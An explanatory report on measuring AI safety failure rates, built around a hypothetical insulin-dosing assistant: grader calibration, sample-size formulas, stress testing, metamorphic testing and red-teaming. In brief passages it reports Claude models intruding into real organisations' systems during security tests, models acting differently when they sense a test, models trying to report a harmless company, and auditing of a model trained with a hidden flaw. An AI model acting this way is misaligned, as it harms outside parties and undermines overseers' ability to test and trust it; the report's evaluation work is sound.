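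Suppose three specialists would accept at most 12, 16 and 18 units, and the assistant recommends 15. The dose counts as dangerous if one objection is enough, but as safe if the majority decides. The company has to choose a rule before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one lets the assistant pass. If specialists split like this in just 1% of conversations, the choice could change the measured rate by up to one percentage point, which is a hundred times the company's limit.

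Automatic scoring avoids disagreements between people but can still be wrong. OpenAI had experienced software engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had often failed. In 59.4% of them, the hidden tests or the description had serious flaws. Some tests rejected working solutions for not using a function name that the description never mentioned. The 138 problems were not a random sample, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Three experts had checked every problem before the benchmark was released. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are also broken.

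### Language models as graders

Specialists cannot read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so developers often use a second language model to grade the first one's answers. This grader makes errors too, and they distort the result in a predictable way. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous doses it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe doses it clears. Its flags include the dangerous doses it catches and the safe ones it mistakes for dangerous:

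observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. To use it, the company needs a *calibration set*, answers that both the specialists and the grader have judged, to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

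The correction works well for common errors. Suppose a grader catches 90% of incomplete answers, clears 95% of complete ones, and flags 13.5% of all answers. The true rate of incomplete answers is then (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests the correction on votes by people who compared answers from two chatbots. A model's verdicts distorted the win rates of six chatbots, and the correction removed most of the distortion. However, the resulting 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

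For failures as rare as the insulin company's, the correction is almost useless. Suppose the grader flags 90% of dangerous doses and clears 99% of safe ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would produce these results on average:

| Dangerous doses | Flags | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 100.9 | 1.01% |
| 2 | 101.8 | 1.02% |
| 10 | 108.9 | 1.09% |

Even if the assistant never recommends a dangerous dose, a grader with a 1% false alarm rate will flag about 1% of answers, a hundred times the failure rate the company allows. The number of flags typically varies by about ten between tests of this size, so the company couldn't tell a perfect assistant from one that fails ten times as often as it allows.

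*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse to convert a limit on true failures into a limit on flags. With this grader, "at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous" becomes "at most 1.0089% flagged", and almost all of that 1.0089% is false alarms.

A bigger test would reduce the random variation in the number of flags, but the company would still have to know the grader's specificity very precisely. If it estimated 99.1% when the truth was 99%, the formula would turn a true rate of 1 in 10,000 into about 12 in 10,000. Specialists would have to label more than a million safe conversations to make the typical error in the corrected rate as small as the limit.

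Specialists' time may be better spent scoring test answers directly than calibrating the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when a large calibration set gives a more precise result than having people score the same number of test answers. By their formula, a grader that is right 99% of the time on both good and bad answers is worth calibrating only if the true failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. For calibration to be worthwhile at a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the grader could make only about one error in 10,000 verdicts.

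The grader is more useful for choosing which conversations the specialists read. In the example, they would check about 101 flagged conversations out of 10,000 and discard the false alarms. They would still miss the dangerous doses that the grader cleared, so the company would need to know the grader's sensitivity, which it could estimate by planting dangerous doses among safe ones. The correction works even if the calibration set contains far more failures than real use does, as long as the grader handles planted failures the same way as real ones.

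*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in six months, and that a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The team rewrote the grading instructions to require clear and serious failures, chose the best model for each kind of failure, and ran many of the graders up to five times, counting a failure only if every run agreed. On a set of invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%.

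Counting a failure only when every run of a grader flags it can hide real failures. If a grader catches 90% of dangerous doses and its runs are independent, all three runs will flag a given dangerous dose only 73% of the time. MagicSchool's graders caught all 570 severe failures that the team invented as a check, but these were deliberately obvious. A dose that is dangerous only because of an injection mentioned ten messages earlier would be a harder test. Repeated runs of one model also tend to repeat its mistakes, so they remove fewer false alarms than independent graders would.

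A grader's accuracy can change as well. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's graders, the share of answers it passed as factually accurate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, with no comparable change in the answers. A grader's accuracy can also depend on which system it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the calibration. In one comparison of two models, using the same calibration for both made the worse one look clearly better. The insulin company should therefore recalibrate its grader whenever it changes the grader or the assistant.

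### A realistic but isolated environment

The test environment has to resemble the product closely. The insulin company should test the complete assistant, with its chat window, unit converter, dose checker and stored conversations, because these parts can interact to produce a dangerous dose. The environment should also avoid obvious signs of a test, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

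At the same time, the test should not be able to affect the outside world. The test version should use invented patient records and have no connection to real users' phones or insulin pens. Isolation matters even more for AI agents, because they can take actions as well as write text. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, after a mistake left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic believes isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents, but it also faults the models for disregarding evidence that the systems were real.

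## How many tests show that an error rate is low

Suppose the insulin company tests its assistant on conversations that represent real use, specialists score every answer correctly, and no answer contains a dangerous dose. The true rate of dangerous doses may still be above zero, because a test can miss rare failures. How high the rate could be depends mainly on how many conversations the company tested.

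### Tests without a failure

If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose with probability p in each conversation, it gets through n independent conversations without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean conversations support a rate below about 3 in 1,000, and 10,000 support a rate below about 3 in 10,000. For the company's limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives:

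n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) = 29,956

The "95% confidence" of this result means that an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose in at least 1 of 10,000 conversations would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The company can generate 29,956 conversations cheaply, but one specialist would need about 2,500 hours to score them at five minutes each. If the specialists overlook a tenth of the dangerous doses, the company instead needs about 33,300 conversations in which they find none. Each limit also needs its own test. Testing the limit of 1 in 1,000 for users who have already injected takes 2,995 conversations with such users, and testing a limit of 1 in 10,000 for users with kidney disease would take another 29,956.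 Some sampling methods need fewer tests because they make failures more frequent and then correct the estimated error rate to account for this.

### Tests with some failures

If one conversation produces a dangerous dose, the company can still meet its limit with a larger test. It now needs the n at which an assistant with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of producing one failure or none:

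(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The answer is about 47,400. The same method works for any number of failures:

| Dangerous doses found | Conversations needed | Chance that an assistant with half the permitted rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | 169,600 | 77% |

For the last column, an assistant passes if it produces no more dangerous doses than the number in the first column. The smallest test would reject most assistants that are twice as safe as required. The company should choose a row before it starts, because extending the test after a failure gives the assistant a second chance to pass. If the company plans on 29,956 conversations but extends the test to 47,400 whenever it finds exactly one failure, an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% probability of passing instead of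 5%.

These calculations give the upper end of an *exact binomial interval*, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the number of failures found. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A release decision usually needs only the upper end, so the company can allow the whole 5% chance of error at that end.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution (the bell curve). It takes the observed rate and adds a multiple of its standard error, a measure of how much the rate varies by chance between tests of the same size. This works well only when the test finds many failures. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero, which would mean the assistant never fails. With one failure in 30,000 conversations, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.88 in 10,000 and the assistant passes, although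 the exact limit is 1.58 in 10,000.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures. At 30 failures, its upper limit is about 4% lower than the exact one. A large test can still have too few failures for the approximation if almost all the answers are right, and so can a small test with an ordinary error rate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, cites a 2025 finding by Bowyer and colleagues that intervals based on the normal approximation are unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred questions or fewer.

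### Driverless cars and ultra-high reliability

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a test, they used the formula for failure-free testing:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, assuming nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, and cars that really were 20% safer would still have only a 50% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars.

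*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and other mileage estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. The 275 million miles come from the exact formula, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It matters little for the 5 billion miles, because about 43 deaths are expected over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be reasonably accurate.

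The rates of more frequent events are much easier to test. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the hundred cars could show that they match that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now publishes comparisons with human drivers. It reports 5 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 66 that its benchmark for human drivers predicts. For head-on collisions in which an airbag opened, it reports 6 and the benchmark predicts 7, which are too few to show a difference.

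The argument that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates is older than driverless cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, trace it to earlier work on safety-critical systems, which used the term "ultra-high reliability" for targets too strict to confirm with a feasible amount of failure-free testing. A car maker that aimed for one death in 10 billion miles would need about 30 billion miles without a death, which would take the hundred cars well over a thousand years. A chat assistant can hold thousands of conversations at once, so the insulin company is limited by the specialists' time. Scoring enough conversations to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take a lot of that time but is feasible, whereas a limit of 1 in 100 million would require them to score 300 million conversations, which is not.

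### Using evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before the final test. For example, the insulin company may have verified a separate program that blocks doses above a fixed maximum. Bayesian inference can take such knowledge into account by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and few people can justify so much detail. When a test produces few failures or none, the unjustified details can determine the result.

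Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only part of a prior. The assessor states a target rate, ε, a confidence, θ, that the system already meets it, and the lowest failure rate that is technically possible. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the system after the test.

If there are no failures, this worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on the rate ε, the highest rate that meets the target. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes just above the limit p that the test is supposed to establish, since an unacceptable system is most likely to survive the test if it is only slightly unacceptable. After n clean tests:

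confidence that the rate is below p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives, for small rates:

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is 95% divided by 5%. In the published example, the assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car is already a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing that it is at least as safe as human drivers then takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it takes 476 million.

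For the insulin assistant, suppose the target is 1 dangerous dose in a million conversations, a hundred times stricter than the limit. The formula gives:

| Confidence before the test that the target is met | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the prior can reduce the testing needed. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the assistant meets the stricter target is at least 95% confident that it meets the looser limit, and needs no tests. Raising the prior confidence from 80% to 90% halves the amount of testing, yet few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. The prior claim is also much stronger than the conclusion it supports, since the company would need about 3 million clean conversations to establish the target of 1 in a million by testing alone.

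Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on simulations, verified safety subsystems, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They argue that their method at least prevents hidden optimism, because it assumes nothing beyond what the assessor has stated. It also never supports claiming an error rate below the stated target, however long the test. Even with these limits, the assessor's prior claim may be wrong.

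Even one failure can cancel the reduction in required testing. In the example with 90% confidence, one death raises the distance needed to support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles to 3.88 billion miles. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start, would require 1.15 billion. After a failure, under the worst prior, a system that meets its target has the lowest rate technically possible. Such a system would almost never fail, so the failure counts heavily against the claim that the target was met. If the insulin company considered 1 in 100 million the lowest possible rate, a single dangerous dose would raise the requirement in the 90% row from 7,500 conversations to nearly 100,000.

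Small doubts can also add millions of miles of testing. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven its 69 million miles in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car will be no more dangerous there, the car must drive another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it must drive another 170 million.

The method suits systems with a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify separately. The insulin company's dose limiter is one, but it only blocks doses above the maximum, and a smaller dose can still be dangerous for a particular user. The company also has no long record of similar assistants to justify 90% confidence in the rest of the system, so it should plan for the full 29,956 conversations.

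### When tests are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that the result of one test does not affect the chances of the next. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in bursts. The assessor states how much they doubt that the tests are independent, and the method again uses the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

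In their first example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, more tests without failures first raise the assessor's confidence and eventually lower it. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the tests were all easy in the same way or that the scoring missed failures. As the run gets longer, flawed tests or scoring become a more plausible explanation than a system that fails occasionally.

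Simple systems that may have no faults are an exception. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who, before testing, is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults. Clean tests never lower the assessor's confidence in this case, but they can't raise it above about θ / (θ + φ), where θ is the initial 70% and φ is the prior probability that the test results are positively correlated. If φ is 10%, the limit is 87.5%. Confidence can reach 95% only if φ is below about 3.7%.

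For driverless cars, the model implies that a few isolated failures between long successful runs can eventually bring confidence close to certainty, even though a perfect record could not. Such failures are evidence that the tests can detect failures and that failures don't cluster. Each failure still makes the required test much longer.

The insulin company could face the same problem if its simulated users all described their situation unusually clearly. The company would learn little from another 30,000 conversations with the same users. It would learn more by having other people write new simulated users, and by planting dangerous doses to check that the specialists notice them.

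### Clustered data and effective sample size

Test questions often come in groups, such as several versions of one problem or several conversations with one simulated patient. Results within a group tend to be similar, so each additional question adds less information than a question from a new group. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

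Here m is the number of questions per group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

Qiu tested this on school mathematics problems made from templates by changing only details such as names and numbers. A small language model answered 100 problems per test. Its score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between tests when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. With a correlation of 0.74 between versions of the same template, the design effect is 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained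 the true score only 51% of the time.

Suppose the insulin company reaches 29,956 conversations by writing ten versions for each of about 3,000 simulated patients, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 5,400. If no conversation fails, the test supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 1,800. This figure is rough because the formula describes how much an average varies and doesn't give exact limits for very rare failures. The company also can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because every result is the same. Qiu recommends estimating it in advance from a pilot or earlier results. The simplest solution is to simulate more patients and write fewer versions for each.

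Correcting for the grouping afterwards works poorly when there are few groups. With 10 templates, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time, better than 51% but short of 95%. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum for such corrections.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. They show how consistent a model is, which its average accuracy does not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants. Each model attempted each task six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that it would get all four variants right four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers.

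The five best models answered 96% to 98% of tasks correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on consistency, the stricter measure. Differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency. These figures are not estimates of error rates in everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development.

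If errors were spread randomly over all tasks and attempts, a model with 97.8% accuracy on one try would have a 70% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but scored 92.4% on consistency, because its errors were concentrated in a few tasks that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from tasks that it sometimes got right. A correct answer to one variant was weak evidence about the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

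Two versions of the insulin assistant could both recommend a dangerous dose in 1 of 10,000 conversations on average. The first makes errors at random, so anyone who asks it for a dose every day has a 3.6% chance of getting at least one dangerous recommendation in a year. The second recommends a dangerous dose to 1 user in 10,000 every time that user asks, and is safe for everyone else.

They also require different tests. Suppose the company simulates 1,000 users and repeats each conversation 30 times. It has about a 95% chance of seeing the first assistant make an error, the same as if it had simulated 30,000 different users. Repetition doesn't help with the second assistant, so the chance is only about 10%. The company should therefore spend most of its budget on different users and repeat only a sample of the conversations to measure consistency.

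### Recent guidance on uncertainty

Government guidance has begun to cover these problems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions many times can give a very precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. The estimate of generalized accuracy remains less certain, because the test contains only a sample of that population. In NIST's analysis of a science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The insulin company needs to know generalized accuracy, because its users will ask questions that differ from those in its test.

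NIST also recommends considering statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Their answers to the same question were more consistent for problems about simple tables than for those about logical arguments, which the averages did not show. The statistical models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they depend on more assumptions about the data.

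According to ExecutiveGov, a second NIST document, still a draft when the agency invited comments in early 2026, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It advises them to run each question several times, to calculate in advance how many questions they need, and to consider worst-case statistics instead of averages when they assess risk.

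The Network's advice mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a particular way. The insulin company's question is closer to the second kind. The advice would help the company plan and report its test, but the company would still have to choose the limit, the confidence level and the number of failures it will accept.

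## Searching for failures and the conditions that cause them

Ordinary test conversations give the insulin company few failures to learn from. If the assistant only just meets its limit, a test of 29,956 conversations will contain about three dangerous doses. To find more, the company has to search for them deliberately, starting with the situations on its list of hazards.

### Any failure, or the most likely one

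*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in testing systems such as cars and aircraft, where software controls physical equipment. *Falsification* searches for any situation that makes the system fail. *Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability in real use. *Failure probability estimation* predicts how often the system will fail, and it needs different sampling methods.

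Suppose a user of the insulin assistant gives a reading in the wrong unit, leaves out two injections and misspells the name of their insulin. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, that disproves the claim that it is always safe, but hardly anyone would write such a message. Far more users will forget to mention the injection before dinner, so the company should first fix the dangerous recommendations that follow from that omission.

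Random trial and error is slow when failures are rare. Most search methods therefore score each trial by how close it came to a failure, and use the scores to choose what to try next. For two aircraft, the score can be the shortest distance between them. For the insulin assistant, it could be the gap between the recommended dose and the highest dose specialists would accept. These methods treat the system as a *black box*, meaning they need only its inputs and outputs. This makes them suitable for large neural networks, but they can't prove that no failures remain.

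### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method for finding the most likely failure:

1. A simulator runs the system in its environment, one step at a time.
2. A probability model states how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a sudden turn by another aircraft.
3. A search agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, chooses a disturbance at every step.
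4. For each choice, the agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is a negative number, and it is lower for rarer disturbances.
5. At the end of the run, the agent receives a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty, which is smaller the closer the system came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the agent gets the highest reward by causing a failure through the most probable sequence of disturbances. Suppose 1 in 50 users leaves out an injection and, independently, 1 in 200 mistypes their reading. The reward for a dangerous dose that requires only the missing injection is ln(1/50) = −3.9 plus the bonus. If the dose requires both mistakes, the reward is lower, at ln(1/50 × 1/200) = −9.2 plus the bonus. The company would have to supply these probabilities,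 and errors in them could lead the agent to a less probable failure.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. The agent found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

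The team then sorted the failures by cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received the same instruction and stayed at similar heights, because ACAS X coordinated aircraft only in pairs. Its developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures happened only when a pilot swerved violently at the last moment. The team judged these even rarer than its probability model implied, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots receive.

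The method can also search for situations in which one system fails and another does not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X allowed a near-collision and TCAS, the older system, did not. It found 39 on which only TCAS allowed one.

### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

Once the agent has found a failure, it can raise its reward by making that failure slightly more probable, and it gains nothing from finding a different kind. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for 25 failures in a simulation of two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked too close to a car that had already stopped, and the car could not have avoided the failure.

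With an added reward for failures unlike those already found, the search returned three kinds. Pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in 6 the second car came too close to the first, and in 4 the first car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian. In a separate experiment, a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules, which removed the collisions for which the car was not to blame.

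Other researchers try to sample from the whole range of failures. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) worked backwards from collisions to estimate how likely each arrangement of cars was to lead to a crash. Five cars have too many possible arrangements to analyse together, so the researchers analysed the car under test with one other car at a time and trained a neural network to combine the results. In one failure they found, another driver signalled a turn but went straight on, and the car under test pulled out too early.

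Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, start many searches from different points so that the searches can find different failures. At a simulated crosswalk, their method found collisions caused by sensor errors and others in which the pedestrian changed course. The two methods they compared it with found only the collisions caused by sensor errors. However, their method needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each disturbance would affect the outcome, which not every simulator can do.

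Some newer methods generate examples of failures with diffusion models, which also power many image generators. In one driving scenario in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model scored 0.43 for coverage of the true failures, while an older sampling method scored 0.24. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) gives this approach a mathematical foundation. Diffusion models can also concentrate on one kind of failure and miss others. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), the researchers first trained one model on cars approaching an intersection from four directions. It missed collisions with cars from the other directions because collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction.

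The insulin company's search could just as easily return 25 versions of the forgotten injection. The simplest fix is to run a separate search for each hazard on the company's list.

### Coverage measures

When a search stops finding new failures, the company needs to know how much of the space of possible situations it has searched. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes measures of how evenly tests fill that space. One of them, discrepancy, is the largest difference between any region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If half the tests fall in a region that makes up a tenth of the space, the difference for that region is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This works for positions and speeds, but to calculate what share of all possible conversations concerns kidney disease, the company must first decide how to measure conversations.

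*Neuron coverage* instead measures activity inside the model, as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Neurons are the small units that make up a neural network, and each outputs a number. The measure comes from ordinary software testing, where testers count the lines of code their tests run, because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run.

The evidence that neuron coverage predicts faults is poor. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage in image-processing networks. Tests with higher coverage found fewer defects and looked less natural. A neuron also takes part in many answers, so activating it for one answer shows little about the others. The insulin company could reach 100% neuron coverage without testing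 a forgotten injection.

### Testing without a known right answer

A simulator can recognise a collision automatically, but a specialist may have to decide whether 14 units is too much for a particular user. *Metamorphic testing* avoids some of this work by comparing a system's answers with each other. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, or none, and checks whether the new answer matches that expectation.

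Suppose a user reports a blood sugar reading of 180 mg/dL and the assistant recommends 6 units of insulin. The tester sends the same message again with the reading converted to the equivalent 10 mmol/L. If the assistant now recommends 15 units, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right dose. Other changes should affect the dose in only one direction. If the user adds that they injected 6 units half an hour ago, the recommended dose must not rise. The company has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure, because specialists accept a range of doses. It also needs other tests, since an assistant that recommends the same dangerous dose both times will pass this one.

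In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces the method to a 1998 report and describes how his group used it on language models. The group collected 191 rules of this kind from earlier research, such as "a paraphrase should not change the answer", and programmed 36 of them. In about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports rates from 0% to 80% for individual rules.

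When the group checked 937 of these violations by hand, only about 62% were real failures. The rest were false alarms, which can occur because a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning or because two differently worded answers are both right. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. The insulin company could expect fewer false alarms when checking doses, because numbers are easier to compare than sentences.

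Another way to detect false alarms is to give the altered cases to people. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions of their symptoms to change the patient's gender or the tone. Physicians and five language models decided whether the patient could stay at home, should see a doctor, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). On more emotional or colloquial versions, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points, much more than the physicians' did.

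Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across all rewrite types, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this comparison favors the physicians because the researchers chose these cases for the physicians' consistency. Still, the models changed their advice when most physicians saw no reason to. Accuracy on the original text is also a poor guide to stability. MedGemma-27B had the lowest accuracy of the five models but lost only 1.3 points.

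### Red-teaming and automated auditing

In *red-teaming*, people try to make a system fail. They usually start with the product, a statement of its intended use, and a list of harms to look for. For the insulin assistant, a good team would include endocrinologists, diabetes nurses, and people who inject insulin, since patients know which details they tend to leave out. The physician-led study of unsafe chatbot answers was an example of red-teaming by experts.

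Developers now automate part of this work with *auditing agents*, language models that are given a description of the behaviour to look for, invent situations in which it might occur, play the user, and follow up on suspicious answers. A second model scores the conversations, and people read the worst-scoring ones. In October 2025, Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri and described a trial on 14 models. Some of the models tried to report an invented company for wrongdoing even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

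In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested an auditing agent on a model that colleagues had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent identified the flaw in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal failures too. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B. With 5 answers per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, 1,554 did, although about 7.5% of all answers were unsafe in both cases. We would expect this if many prompts fail only occasionally. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing none in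 5 tries, but only a 22% chance of producing none in 150.

They could also predict where the hidden failures were. They ranked the prompts that had passed all 5 tries by how closely they resembled known failures in wording or meaning, and the top tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed. The insulin company could rank its conversations the same way to decide which ones to repeat.

However, some of the additional failures may be scoring errors. An automated grader judged the answers, and one of the researchers checked 200 of its judgments and agreed with 80% of them. Even if the grader wrongly flagged only 0.1% of acceptable answers, at 150 answers per prompt it would flag about 14% of the prompts that never fail. Once specialists have confirmed that a dose is dangerous, the insulin company should repeat the conversation to see how often the error recurs.

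### From single failures to causes and subgroups

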